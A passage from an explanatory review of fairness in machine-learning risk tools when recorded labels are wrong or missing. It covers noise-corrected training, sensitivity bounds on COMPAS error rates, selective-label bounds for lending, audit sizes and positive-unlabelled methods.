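A court that relies on a constraint to cancel the bias therefore needs to know which way the labels are wrong. If prejudiced managers or loan officers produced the labels by marking down good candidates, the theorem supports predictive equality. Arrest records are a harder case because they include some wrongful arrests, but they probably omit many more offences, and if so the theorem supports equal true positive rates instead.

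### Correcting the training for label errors

Wang and colleagues also propose two ways to train a fair classifier on labels that are sometimes wrong. Both change the loss, the penalty for mistakes that training minimises. The "surrogate loss" combines the penalties for the two possible labels so that, averaged over the labelling mistakes, the result equals the loss under the true labels. It requires an estimate of how often each group's labels are wrong in each direction. The "peer loss" subtracts a penalty calculated from randomly mismatched people and labels, which discourages the classifier from copying patterns in the noise. It requires only the sum of those two error rates for each group. To estimate the rates, Wang and colleagues train a preliminary model on the noisy labels and count how often its confident predictions disagree with them.

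Both methods also correct the fairness constraint, using error rates adjusted for noise. The adjustment relies on the assumption, questioned earlier, that the flag is unrelated to the true label among people with the same recorded label, so the experiments are better evidence for the methods than the derivation is.

They added errors to the training labels of several datasets, at rates that differed by group and label, and tested on unaltered labels. In the Adult dataset, for example, they flipped 15% of women's high-income labels and 55% of men's, along with 45% of women's low-income labels and 35% of men's. All the classifiers had to satisfy equalised odds. The table shows the largest remaining gap in error rates between groups, in percentage points, with accuracy in brackets. The corrected methods used estimated noise rates.

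| Dataset | No correction | Surrogate loss | Peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 8.4 (76%) | 1.4 (76%) | 1.7 (75%) |
| COMPAS, any arrest, two groups | 3.0 (61%) | 0.4 (62%) | 1.1 (65%) |
| COMPAS, any arrest, four groups | 12.9 (54%) | 2.5 (59%) | 1.4 (58%) |
| COMPAS, violent crime, four groups | 7.2 (52%) | 7.8 (55%) | 0.7 (53%) |
| German credit | 2.7 (71%) | 11.1 (72%) | 1.6 (71%) |
| Law school | 2.7 (90%) | 2.0 (90%) | 0.6 (90%) |

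The peer loss reduced the gap every time. The surrogate loss made the gap much larger in the German data. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the dataset's small size.

Correcting labels that don't need it makes results worse. On the Adult dataset with no errors added to the labels, the gap grew from 0.5 points to 3.5 with the surrogate loss and 3.8 with the peer loss. Accuracy fell from 84% to 77% with the surrogate loss and 81% with the peer loss.

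### What wrong labels do without a constraint

Two other studies deliberately introduced the kind of error that Blum and Stangl consider, but used no fairness constraint. Their results show how much a constraint would need to repair.

Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, used more than 500,000 online account applications to a large European bank, about 1% of them fraudulent. They assigned the applicants to two artificial groups of equal size with the same true fraud rate. In the training data, they then relabelled some of group A's honest applicants as fraudsters, until A's recorded fraud rate was double B's. They left the test labels unchanged and fixed the bank's overall false positive rate at 5%. The models flagged honest applicants in A more often than honest applicants in B.

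When only 1% of a group's applications are fraudulent, mislabelling about one in a hundred of its honest applicants as fraudulent is enough to double the group's recorded fraud rate.

Pombal and colleagues also tried the reverse. They gave group A twice group B's true fraud rate and relabelled some of A's fraudsters as honest until the recorded rates matched. Models trained on these labels had nearly equal false positive and false negative rates across the two groups when tested on correct labels. Adding mistakes to the training data can therefore make a model fairer by this measure. In validation data, the same mistakes would count some fraudsters as negatives and mislead anyone who used those negatives to choose thresholds.

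Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, compared wrong labels with missing people. They planted both in training and validation data and tested on unaltered data. To plant label bias, they took people in the disadvantaged group who had the favourable outcome and gave some or all of them the unfavourable label. To plant under-representation, they removed some or all of the disadvantaged group. The table shows how many percentage points higher the disadvantaged group's false positive rate was than the other group's, for logistic regression:

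| Dataset and grouping | No planted bias | Group entirely missing | 20% mislabelled | All mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, sex | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Violent crime rates, race | 33 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| German credit, age | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |

Mislabelling the disadvantaged group in the training data often made a large difference, while leaving the group out usually made little. In a set of chest X-rays, the share of disease that the model detected initially differed by 1 percentage point between men and women. The gap grew to 6 points when the training data contained no women, and to 48 points when all the women with disease were mislabelled.

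Ceccon and colleagues conclude that when as few as 20% of these labels are wrong, it may be better to leave the group out of the training data. The evidence for this is weak. Leaving the group out gave a smaller gap in six of eight comparisons, but the improvement was clearly larger than the variation between runs in only one of those six.

The damage also depended on how well a model could predict a person's group from other characteristics. In Adult and the violent crime data, a classifier could predict group almost perfectly, and mislabelling widened the gap a lot. In COMPAS and Folktables, it could predict group only moderately well, and no change in the gap was statistically significant. A model that can't distinguish the groups can't learn a bias against only one of them. In Folktables, for instance, mislabelling one group led the model to treat both groups more harshly.

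The Adult figures for sex give a rough idea of how much a constraint can help. Without a constraint, mislabelling 20% of the high-earning women widened the gap by 13 points. In Liao and Naghizadeh's test of predictive equality with the same kind of mistake, the gap grew by only about 0.2 points for every 10% of labels. The two experiments differ in other ways, but the contrast matches the theorem's prediction.

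Fairness methods do not always help this much. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) examines models that outline objects in images. When label bias was deliberately added to a set of face images, three standard fair-training methods brought little or no improvement.

### How much data the theorem needs

*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* tests Blum and Stangl's result on synthetic data built to match their assumptions. The minority is a fifth of the population, the best rule is correct for 60% of people, and each person has three characteristics. The experiment deletes some minority members with the favourable outcome from the training data and imposes equalised odds, which should work when people are missing but labels are correct. It then measures how often the trained model agrees with the best rule on test data with nobody missing.

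With 300 training cases, the constrained model agreed with the best rule for 84% of people on average, rising to 94% with 3,000 cases and 98% with 30,000. With 90% of the minority's favourable cases deleted from the smallest dataset, agreement within the minority was only about 64%. Even with 3,000 training cases, an unconstrained model did better when at most 20% of the minority's favourable cases were missing. The model was a logistic regression with seven parameters, which is about as simple as such models get, so a more complex one would probably need even more data.

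Hardt and colleagues' method of adjusting decisions after training gave very similar results. It needed about 30,000 cases to match the best rule at most levels of bias. With 300 cases and 90% of the minority's favourable outcomes missing, it could not run in 5 of the 50 repetitions, because the underlying model made the same prediction for everyone in one of the groups.

The result did not hold when the base rates differed. In one setting, the best rule flagged half of the minority and a fifth of the majority. Its false positive rates on the true labels were 40% and 14%, so it violated equalised odds even without any bias in the data. Over 50 runs, the model trained with the constraint agreed with the best rule for an average of 42% of the minority, worse than tossing a coin. Adjusting decisions after training generally did even worse for the minority. The method used during training could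 leave a small gap between the groups to improve accuracy, whereas the adjustment closed the gap exactly.

Even when base rates were equal, the unequal label errors described earlier reduced agreement with the best rule about as much for the adjustment as for the constraint during training. Suppose outcomes are evenly split in each group, but 40% of the majority's labels contradict the best rule and only 20% of the minority's do. Judged against those labels, the best rule appears correct for 60% of the majority's positives and negatives and 80% of the minority's, so it fails equalised odds, as the theory predicts. The experiments did not impose predictive equality alone, which is the constraint to use for wrongful positives according to the theorem.

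Randomness in the adjustment can also make experiments like these hard to interpret. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) uses the software package Fairlearn to evaluate group thresholds in eight domains, including law school, lending and agriculture. Otherwise identical runs gave different results because Fairlearn applies the kind of lottery described earlier and the researchers had not fixed its random seed. Anyone who adds label errors and compares single runs could easily mistake the effect of the lottery for the effect of the errors.

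## How much label error would overturn a finding of equal rates?

An analyst rarely knows which reoffenders the police missed, but may have a rough idea how many. Sensitivity analysis fixes the amount of label error at that estimate, assumes nothing about who is mislabelled, and works out which true rates are still possible. The breakdown level of a finding is the smallest amount of error that could make it false.

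### From a number of errors to a range of rates

In the earlier example of an adjustment that created a gap, group B had 700 recorded negatives, 100 of whom had in fact reoffended. After the adjustment, the court flagged 140 of the 700, a measured false positive rate of 20%. Suppose the analyst knows that 100 of the labels are wrong but doesn't know those people's scores. If the court flagged none of the 100, all 140 flags fell on the 600 true negatives, and the true rate is 23.3%. If it flagged all of them, only 40 flags fell on true negatives, and the true rate is 6.7%. The actual rate was 13.5%, but an analyst who has only this range can't tell whether B's rate is above or below group A's 20%.

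For any group, let *N* be the number of recorded negatives, *F* the number of those whom the court flags, *H* the number of hidden positives among them, and *x* the number of hidden positives whom the court flags. Then

true FPR = (*F* − *x*) / (*N* − *H*)

Once *H* is fixed, only *x* is unknown. It lies somewhere between 0 and *H*, so

(*F* − *H*) / (*N* − *H*) ≤ true FPR ≤ *F* / (*N* − *H*)

If *H* is larger than *F*, the lower limit is zero. If *H* is larger than the number of unflagged recorded negatives, the upper limit is 100%. In their 2020 paper on noisy labels, Fogliato and colleagues prove the same bounds using shares of the group instead of counts. They also show the bounds are sharp, meaning the data alone cannot narrow them.

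The derivation assumes that the noise is one-sided, meaning that police miss some reoffenders but nobody has a recorded arrest for a crime they did not commit. Fogliato and colleagues admit that this assumption is implausible in practice and say they adopt it to keep the algebra simple.

The bounds give a direct answer for an adjustment that looks exact. Suppose two groups both have a measured false positive rate of 20%, and a gap of five points between the true rates would matter. The table shows what share of the recorded negatives would have to be hidden positives to produce such a gap:

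| Where the hidden positives are | Share needed for a five-point gap |
|---|---|
| One group only, all flagged | 5.9% |
| One group only, 60% flagged | 11.1% |
| One group only, none flagged | 20% |
| Both groups, all flagged in one and none in the other | 4.8% in each |

When false positive rates are low, hidden positives can more easily put the true rate far below the measured rate than far above it. Correcting the label of a flagged hidden positive removes a false positive from the count, while correcting an unflagged one only shrinks the denominator.

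### Equal offence rates in Broward County

Fogliato and colleagues use the method on the COMPAS dispute to ask whether the gap in error rates would disappear if white defendants reoffended as often as Black defendants but were caught less often. Some commentators had dismissed the gap as a by-product of different rearrest rates, but those rates might not reflect how often each group reoffends.

In ProPublica's file, 966 of the 2,454 white defendants (39.4%) had a new arrest, against 51.4% of Black defendants. The offence rates would be equal if the records missed 296 white reoffenders, about 12% of the white defendants, and no Black ones. In that case, 1,192 white defendants did not reoffend. COMPAS flagged 349 of the white defendants with no recorded new arrest, so the true false positive rate for white defendants would lie between 53 out of 1,192, if all 296 missed reoffenders were flagged,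 and 349 out of 1,192, if none were.

The same reasoning gives ranges for the false negative rate and the positive predictive value (PPV):

| Hidden white reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | False positive rate | False negative rate | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.3% | 60.0% | 59% |
| 69 (the rate for recorded negatives) | 23.5% | 54.5% | 67% |
| 155 (the rate for recorded positives) | 16.3% | 47.7% | 77% |
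| All 296 | 4.4% | 36.5% | 94% |
| *Black defendants, as recorded* | *44.9%* | *28.0%* | *63%* |

Equal offence rates would not remove the disparity. Whatever the hidden reoffenders' scores, the white false positive rate would stay at least 15 points below the Black rate, and the white false negative rate would stay above the Black rate. This is because a tool must flag the same share of two groups if they have the same base rate and the same error rates, and COMPAS flagged 35% of white defendants and 59% of Black defendants.

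Both gaps would probably be wider than the recorded ones. The gap in false positive rates narrows only in the unlikely case, described earlier, that COMPAS flagged fewer than about 23% of the hidden reoffenders, and the gap in false negative rates narrows only if it flagged more than about 52%. The two gaps therefore can't both narrow, which Fogliato and colleagues prove in general for tools that flag recorded positives more often than recorded negatives. Northpointe's defence also weakens. If police missed white reoffenders regardless of their scores, 77% of flagged white defendants reoffended, compared with 63% of flagged Black defendants.

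The formula also gives the breakdown level for ProPublica's finding. The white false positive rate could reach 44.9% only if the records missed about 710 white reoffenders, 29% of white defendants, and COMPAS had flagged none of them.

That figure assumes the Black defendants' records are complete. Fogliato and colleagues say that this second assumption only simplifies the presentation and does not affect the results qualitatively. The bounds apply to each group separately, so they are easy to extend to Black defendants, but doing so changes the breakdown level a lot. If hidden reoffenders make up the same share of both groups, the true false positive rates could be equal once that share reaches 11%. Equality at that level would require COMPAS to have flagged every hidden Black reoffender and no hidden white one. Nobody would expect such an extreme pattern, but the arrest records can't rule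 it out.

Fogliato and colleagues examined how realistic the extremes are by simulating a court that flags the riskier half of defendants. In the simulation, the chance of getting caught either rises or falls with risk. The hidden reoffenders were spread across the range of scores, and the court never flagged all of them. The researchers conclude that the worst-case bounds are probably too cautious.

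A finding that two groups are equal is usually more fragile than a finding that they are far apart. COMPAS appeared to be calibrated by race, but on one standard test, 20 white defendants whose reoffending went unrecorded would be enough to overturn that result if all of them had a score of 8. If at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any score could have gone unrecorded, 30 would be enough.

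Label error can also overturn a finding of bias. In Pennsylvania sentencing data, a score that Fogliato and colleagues built appeared to overstate the risk of white offenders. The records showed 13,552 white reoffenders. If there were another 1,001 unrecorded reoffenders with suitable scores, or 6.9% of the new total, the score would look calibrated. Correcting it to match arrests might therefore introduce bias instead of removing it.

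### Why "possible" is weaker than "achieved"

In a supplement to the same paper, Fogliato and colleagues tested Hardt and colleagues' adjustment. They trained a logistic regression on 70% of the COMPAS data to predict a new arrest, adjusted its decisions, and evaluated them on the other 30%. They compared it with the unadjusted regression, a classifier trained under a fairness constraint, and COMPAS at a higher cut-off. Each flagged about 30% of defendants.

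For the unadjusted regression and for COMPAS, no pattern of hidden reoffending could make the error measures equal, even if the records missed reoffending by as many as 20% of white defendants. For the two classifiers with a fairness step, equality became possible once that share exceeded 8%, which is less than the 12% needed for equal offence rates.

A group's measured false positive rate always lies within its own bounds, because the court may have flagged hidden positives exactly as often as other recorded negatives. If the adjustment had matched the groups' false positive rates perfectly on the test data, the true rates could therefore have been equal at every level of hidden reoffending, including zero. The 8% threshold presumably reflects the other measures the paper tracks, false negative rates and PPV, or an imperfect match on the test data.

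Equality is "possible" if at least one pattern of errors would produce it. At a hidden share of 12%, the constrained classifier came close to equality if it had flagged about a third of the hidden reoffenders. If it had flagged a different proportion of them, the gap would widen. Suppose an adjustment gives white and Black defendants the same measured false positive rate of 20%, but 296 of the 1,488 white defendants recorded as not reoffending actually did reoffend. The true white rate could then be anything from almost zero to 25%. That range includes the 20% needed for equality, but the data don't show that 20% is more likely than any other value.

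Bounds of this kind can rule out equality but can't show that it holds. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the two fairness methods perform better under label noise than the unconstrained ones. That is right in the limited sense that the adjusted decisions might be fair to people who did not reoffend, while the unadjusted ones could not have had equal error measures if the records for Black defendants were complete.

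### Which fairness measures are most fragile?

Deriving a new formula for every kind of error and every fairness measure would be slow, so *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues, 2024) uses a computer search instead. The analyst draws a causal graph, a diagram with arrows showing which variables influence which, and sets a limit on the amount of error. The program then searches for the largest and smallest gaps between groups that fit the data, the graph and the limit. The search is feasible because group, outcome and flag each take only a few values, so they can depend on one another in only finitely many ways. The program's bounds on the gap are valid even if it stops early.

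The program reproduced the COMPAS bounds exactly. Fawkes and colleagues then reversed the one-sided assumption and supposed that every reoffender has a record but some people recorded as reoffending are innocent. If 296 of the white defendants with a new arrest were innocent, they would belong among the negatives, and the true false positive rate would lie between 19.6% and 36.2% instead of between 4.4% and 29.3%.

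Fawkes and colleagues also removed the arrow from a person's characteristics to the recording error, which makes the errors unrelated to the score. The range for the false negative rate then shrank to a single value. They take this as a warning that an unrealistic assumption can create false confidence, and recommend starting with few assumptions and adding others later, so that an analyst can see which one produces a reassuring answer.

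The framework covers three problems. The recorded outcome may be a poor proxy, the data may cover only some people, or the institution's own policies may affect the outcome. For example, a bank that charges some borrowers higher interest makes them more likely to default. Fawkes and colleagues reviewed standard datasets from fairness research and judged that each one tied to a real decision had at least one of these problems, and that about 60% had all three.

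For 14 datasets, they trained 18 classifiers each, combining three types of model with six fairness constraints, and calculated how large the true gap could be as the error increased. Averaged over the datasets, the measures ranked as follows:

| Measure | How well it withstood errors |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Best |
| Equal false positive rates, or equal false negative rates | In between |
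| Equalised odds | Worse than either rate alone |
| Equal predictive values | Worst |

Equalised odds does worse than predictive equality because Fawkes and colleagues score it by the larger of the two gaps. Demographic parity is robust because it does not depend on outcomes.

The ranking varies by dataset. On the COMPAS and Adult data, parity of positive predictive values was clearly the most fragile. On the German credit and law school data, parity of negative predictive values and of false negative rates tended to be more fragile. Predictive equality was not the most fragile measure in either pair of datasets. One likely reason is that negatives are often the larger class, so a given number of wrong labels is a smaller share of the false positive rate's denominator.

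An in-between result can still be poor. Fawkes and colleagues took a classifier trained for equalised odds on the Adult data and allowed up to 5% of labels to be wrong and up to 5% of people to be missing. The gap could then reach its maximum possible value. High-earning women make up only a few per cent of that dataset, so errors on this scale could change almost any conclusion about them.

### Bounds when the labels are missing

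Selective labels need a different calculation, because the analyst knows which people lack an outcome and what their scores are. Fawkes and colleagues tried such a calculation on Dutch census data by hiding the outcomes of people with low predicted probabilities and letting each hidden outcome take any value.

In the earlier example of selective labels, Group B had 300 low-scoring negatives, all released. Suppose it also had 600 high scorers, all of whom the court would now flag. Past judges released 200 of them, half of whom stayed out of trouble, and jailed the other 400. The measured false positive rate is 100 out of 400, or 25%. That is correct if all 400 jailed people would have reoffended, but if none of them would have, the true rate is 500 out of 800, or 62.5%. The measured rate is the lowest possible here because everyone without a label is flagged.

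That range is too wide to be much use, and few people would believe either extreme. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, narrow it by assuming a limit on how far detained people's risk can differ from that of released people with the same recorded characteristics. In one version, the analyst sets a minimum and a maximum for the ratio of the two risks. A ratio of 1 for everybody means labels are missing at random.

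In group B, half of the released high scorers reoffended. If the 400 jailed high scorers were at least as likely to reoffend, but at most one and a half times as likely, between 50% and 75% of them would have reoffended, leaving between 100 and 200 negatives. The true false positive rate would then be between 200 out of 500 and 300 out of 600, or 40% to 50%. This range is much more useful than 25% to 62.5%, and under this assumption the measured 25% is too low.

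With many kinds of defendant, the analyst has to choose a risk for each kind within its limits. The highest false positive rate comes from assuming the lowest allowed risk for detained people the tool flags and the highest allowed risk for detained people it does not flag. The assumed risks affect both the number of false positives and the total number of negatives, so the problem is a linear-fractional program, which maximises or minimises a ratio of two linear expressions. A standard substitution turns it into an ordinary linear program. Rambachan and colleagues also derive bounds for the difference between two groups.

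The limits can come from evidence instead of judgement. A lender may know whether a refused applicant defaulted on a credit card elsewhere. A court that assigns cases to judges at random can compare lenient judges with strict ones, as in the New York bail study. Rambachan and colleagues prefer limits on outcomes to limits on how unrecorded information influenced past decisions, because it is hard to reason about what was in a judge's mind.

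Valdrighi and colleagues give a related formula for lenders who assign stand-in outcomes to refused applicants. The measured share of creditworthy applicants who are accepted equals the true share multiplied by κ, the actual number of creditworthy applicants divided by the number in the filled-in data. If κ differs between groups, the true rates are unequal when the measured rates are equal. A limit on the errors in the stand-in outcomes therefore limits the true gap between groups.

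Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to 372,346 personal loan applications to Commonwealth Bank of Australia from 2017 to 2019. Only about a third became loans; in the other cases, the bank refused or the applicant did not accept the terms. They built a credit score from the funded loans and compared its errors for applicants below and above the median income.

If outcomes were missing at random, the score's mean squared error was 24% larger for the lower-income group. This gap could disappear only if unfunded applicants were up to 1.69 times as likely to default as funded applicants with the same characteristics. It would be reasonable to ask a banker whether a ratio of 1.69 is plausible.

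Rambachan and colleagues did not calculate a breakdown level for false positive rates at a particular cut-off. Their closest result is for the area under the ROC curve, which summarises how well a score separates positives from negatives, with 0.5 being no better than chance. The area was 0.603 for higher-income applicants and 0.616 for lower-income applicants, so the score seemed to work about equally well for both. With a ratio of up to 1.25, the ranges were 0.567 to 0.653 and 0.581 to 0.654. Rambachan and colleagues say that this rules out any disparity, but overlapping ranges show only that the areas could be equal. The area could also be about 0.09 higher for lower-income applicants, or about 0.07 higher for higher-income applicants, at least if the two groups' missing outcomes can vary separately.

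### Can another rule do better whatever the missing labels are?

Liu and colleagues use the fairness-accuracy frontier to study whether a better rule exists, which a court cannot determine from bounds on a single rule. A rule is on the frontier if no other rule is at least as good on accuracy in each of the two groups and on fairness between them, and better on at least one of these three measures. Regulators care about this because American employment law, for example, can forbid a selection procedure if an equally effective and less discriminatory alternative exists.

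Missing labels make it hard to evaluate both the current rule and every rival. Liu and colleagues solve this problem for the case where performance is measured by accuracy (the share of people the rule classifies correctly) and fairness by demographic parity, without making assumptions about how past judges chose whom to release. Missing outcomes don't affect demographic parity, so only the accuracy of the current rule and of its rival is uncertain.

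Their method fills in each missing label with the current rule's prediction, so the current rule is counted as making no mistakes about people without labels. If another rule still does better, it would do better whatever the missing outcomes were.

Suppose the current rule flags everyone with a certain kind of record. Judges released 100 such people, 90 of whom did not reoffend, and jailed another 50. The method assumes the worst case, that all 50 would have reoffended. Flagging all 150 people then makes 90 mistakes and releasing them makes 60, so releasing them would still be more accurate. A full alternative has to improve accuracy in both groups and must not widen the gap between the shares flagged. When the current rule fails the test, Liu and colleagues show how to construct a single alternative that meets both conditions for every possible set of missing labels. It can be applied without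 knowing anyone's group.

A rule that passes the test may still be inefficient, because passing means only that some set of missing labels would put it on the frontier. The method also needs past judges to have released some people with each kind of record, and both outcomes to have been observed among them.

This result does not cover predictive equality, because the false positive rate divides by the number of negatives, which depends on the missing labels. Liu and colleagues are exploring whether the approach extends to other measures of loss. Those measures are averages over everyone in a group, so even that extension would not apply directly to the false positive rate.

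Locating the frontier exactly for other losses requires assuming that labels are missing at random and that every kind of person has some chance of having a label and some chance of lacking one.

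## How can thresholds be set when recorded labels are known to contain errors?

An analyst who knows how many of a group's recorded negatives are hidden positives can correct the measured false positive rate before choosing a cut-off. Rearranging the earlier identity gives

true FPR = (measured FPR − *r* × TPR) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is again the share of recorded negatives who are hidden positives. The validation data supply both measured rates. The measured true positive rate is correct as long as hidden positives are the only mistakes and are unrelated to the score.

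In the example where group A's records were complete, group B's records listed 100 of its 400 positives as negatives. These made up 100 of B's 700 recorded negatives, so *r* is 1/7. B's measured false positive rate was 27.1% and its true positive rate was 70%. The formula gives a corrected false positive rate of 20%, the same as A's, so B's cut-off needs no change. In general, the analyst calculates the corrected rate at every possible cut-off in each group and picks a pair where the rates match.

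The result depends on a good estimate of *r*. Suppose the records miss 25% of positives in B, but an analyst thinks they miss 15%. From B's 300 recorded positives, the analyst will infer about 53 hidden positives instead of 100, and the corrected rate will be 23.6%. If the analyst guesses 35%, it will be 14.3%. Both corrected rates are closer to the true rate of 20% than the uncorrected 27.1% is. A guess above about 47% makes the corrected rate negative, which is impossible, so either the guess is too high or the hidden positives have different scores from the recorded ones.

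The second possibility is more dangerous because the corrected rate can look reasonable. In the earlier variation where the court flagged only 10 of B's 100 hidden positives, the measured false positive rate was 18.6% and the measured true positive rate was 90%. Even with the correct *r*, the formula gives a false positive rate of 6.7%. The true rate is 20%, so the uncorrected rate is much closer.

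### Errors in both directions

Some recorded positives may really be negatives, such as people the police arrested by mistake. If *s* is their share of the recorded positives, and all mistakes are unrelated to the score, then

true FPR = [(1 − *s*) × measured FPR − *r* × measured TPR] / (1 − *r* − *s*)

Suppose B's records also list 60 of its 600 negatives as positives. B now has 640 recorded negatives, including 100 who are actually positive, and 360 recorded positives, including 60 who are actually negative. The measured false positive rate is 27.8% and the measured true positive rate is 61.7%. The formula again gives a false positive rate of 20%.

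The correction becomes unstable when *r* + *s* is close to 1, because the recorded labels then contain almost no information about the true ones. If *r* and *s* are both 40%, the denominator is 0.2, and a one-point error in the measured false positive rate becomes a three-point error in the corrected rate.

### Where the error rates come from

One way to estimate the share of offenders that the records miss is an anonymous survey that asks people whether they have committed an offence and whether the police arrested them for it. The estimates can be compared between groups only if people in both groups are equally willing to admit offences and the respondents resemble the court's defendants. The survey won't show whether the missed offenders had high or low scores unless it also collects the information that the score uses.

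Another approach is to estimate how many reoffenders are missing by comparing two imperfect records of the same people. Suppose the police have recorded 300 reoffenders, and probation officers separately identify 200, of whom 150 are also in the police records. The police caught 75% of the people on the probation list. If they caught the same share of all reoffenders, there were 400 in total. This estimate assumes that neither record contains false accusations and that the two miss people independently. If people who evade the police also tend to evade probation officers, the estimate of how many are missing will be too low.

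Hochstedler Webb, Riley and Wells (2023), in *An assessment of racial disparities in pretrial decision-making using misclassification models*, take this idea further with data on 1,990 defendants in Prince William County, Virginia. The data don't show who later reoffended or missed court, so they treat the recommendation of the state's risk tool and the judge's decision as two imperfect measures of whether each defendant would have done so. Their model predicts this hidden outcome from four risk factors (missed court dates, unemployment, drug abuse and violent arrests) and lets the error rates of the tool and the judge vary by race. The model would fit the data equally well if the labels for its two outcomes were swapped, so they assume that the tool does better than chance.

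The researchers estimate that, among defendants who would not have committed misconduct, judges detained 39.7% of those who were white and 51.4% of those who were Black. These are false positive rates by race, estimated without any true labels. But the tool bases its recommendation on much the same risk factors as the model, so the hidden outcome may be closer to "has a record that the tool rates as risky" than to actual misconduct. That would explain why the tool appears to be right about 99.6% of the people who would not have committed misconduct. The model also assumes that race has no bearing on the true outcome among defendants with the same four risk factors, so it counts any remaining racial difference as an error by the tool or the judge. The researchers checked their estimation methods on simulated data, but had no true outcomes for the Virginia defendants.

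A third approach uses only the noisy data. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called confident learning, which looks for labels that are unlikely given a trained model's predictions. It treats a recorded negative as a probable positive if its predicted risk is above the average for recorded positives. A corresponding rule identifies probable negatives among the recorded positives. The method assumes that labelling mistakes depend only on the true label.

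The method also needs outcomes that a model can predict almost with certainty, and rearrest is not that predictable. Suppose the model is the score for group A in the ROC example, where every label is correct. Recorded positives have an average risk of 66%, so the 80 negatives who score 70% or 90% look mislabelled, as do the 80 positives who score 10% or 30%. After scaling up to cover the people it can't classify, the method would estimate that 20% of the recorded negatives and 20% of the recorded positives are wrong. With those figures and a cut-off of 70%, the two-way formula changes A's false positive rate from the correct 16% to zero, because the method counts the court's errors as label errors.

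Images are more suitable, because a photograph of a cat is nearly always recognisable as a cat. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports an image method that needs no correct labels and detects between 54% and 96% of the true error rate. Even with images, the lowest result is about as inaccurate as assuming the records miss 15% when they miss 25%.

### How large does an audit have to be?

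Auditing a random sample of cases requires fewer assumptions. Auditors establish the true label of each sampled case, at extra cost. This works only if the true labels can be found. A doctor can reread a patient's file, for example, but nobody can look up crimes that the police never discovered.

The simplest use of an audit is to ignore the recorded labels and compare the groups on the audited cases alone. If both false positive rates are near *f*, the number of true negatives needed in each group is

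*n* = 2 × *f* × (1 − *f*) × (1.96 / margin)²

where 1.96 gives the usual 95% confidence. At rates near 20%, estimating the difference to within three points takes about 1,370 true negatives per group. The auditor doesn't know in advance who the negatives are, so the number of cases to check is larger. If 60% of each group are negatives:

| Margin for the difference | True negatives per group | Cases to audit per group |
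|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 490 | 820 |
| 3 points | 1,370 | 2,280 |
| 1 point | 12,300 | 20,500 |

Gao and Gronsbell (2025) note in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* that labelling one hospital discharge summary can take ten minutes. At that speed, labelling 2,280 summaries would take 380 hours for each group.

### Correcting a large file with a small audit

A much smaller audit is enough if the analyst combines it with the recorded labels. Suppose B's file is ten times larger than before, with 7,000 recorded negatives, of whom the court flagged 1,900. The auditor checks 200 flagged people and finds 74 hidden positives, then checks 200 unflagged people and finds 12. So about 63% of the 1,900 flagged people (1,197) are true negatives, as are about 94% of the 5,100 unflagged people (4,794). The estimated false positive rate is 1,197 out of 5,991, or 20%.

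This estimate is accurate to within about two points. If group A has similar records and gets the same audit, the difference between the groups is accurate to within about three points. This takes 400 audited cases per group instead of 2,280, because the file already shows how many recorded negatives the court flagged, and the audit only has to estimate how many of them are mislabelled.

The calculation also works when hidden positives have unusual scores, because it measures their share separately among flagged and unflagged people. If true negatives may be missing from the list for reasons related to the score, the auditor also has to check some recorded positives.

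To choose a cut-off instead of testing one, the auditor can sample cases from several score bands. Each recorded negative gets a weight equal to the share of audited cases in its score band that were truly negative. For a false positive rate of 20%, the analyst sets the cut-off so that people above it have 20% of the total weight.

*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), which corrects labels that an AI assigned to job postings, warns that a simple random sample contains almost no missed cases when they are rare, so the auditor should sample separately from different parts of the data. It also advises that the person checking labels work blind, which in a court would mean hiding the defendant's score and race.

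Gao and Gronsbell have a more general method. They fit a regression in each group that predicts the true label from the score, the flag and any other useful information, then average its predictions over a much larger set of unaudited cases. The recorded label could be one of the predictors. If the regression includes the score and the flag, the estimate approaches the right answer as the audit grows, even if the regression has the wrong form. In tests on health records and medical images, the variance was about half that from the audited cases alone, roughly the same reduction as doubling the size of the audit. The method requires the auditor to choose the cases uniformly at random.

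### Treating recorded negatives as unknown

If the records miss many positives but never record a negative as positive, an analyst can trust the recorded positives and treat everyone else as unlabelled. *Fairness-aware Model-agnostic Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (Wu and He, 2022) uses this idea in a method called FairPUL, which assumes that the records capture a random share *c* of all positives. A person's chance of having a recorded arrest is then *c* times their chance of having reoffended, so dividing by *c* gives the true risk. FairPUL uses these risks to estimate each group's error rates, then searches for the adjustment that brings the groups' rates closest together.

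Wu and He tested it by hiding 10% of the positive labels in the training data. The table shows the F1 score, which combines the true positive rate and the positive predictive value (1 is perfect). The brackets show the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, in percentage points.

| Method | COMPAS | German credit | Heroin use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrecorded people treated as negatives, no fairness step | 0.53 (18.0) | 0.47 (6.8) | 0.75 (14.2) |
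| The same, with Hardt and colleagues' adjustment | 0.41 (3.4) | 0.45 (5.9) | 0.76 (11.1) |
| FairPUL for equalised odds | 0.65 (0.5) | 0.58 (4.5) | 0.87 (5.6) |
| All labels known, no fairness step | 0.60 (19.4) | 0.57 (5.3) | 0.78 (13.0) |

On COMPAS, FairPUL probably only seems to do better with missing labels than an ordinary model does with all of them. Positives make up 47% of the dataset, so a rule that flags everybody has an F1 score of 0.64 and no gap between groups. When Wu and He hid half of the positive labels, the version of FairPUL that equalises only one rate still scored 0.644, compared with 0.650 when none were hidden. This is what we would expect if FairPUL flags nearly everyone whatever the labels are. Wu and He dismiss the fairness of a model that flags nobody as "fake", and the same objection applies to a model that flags everybody.

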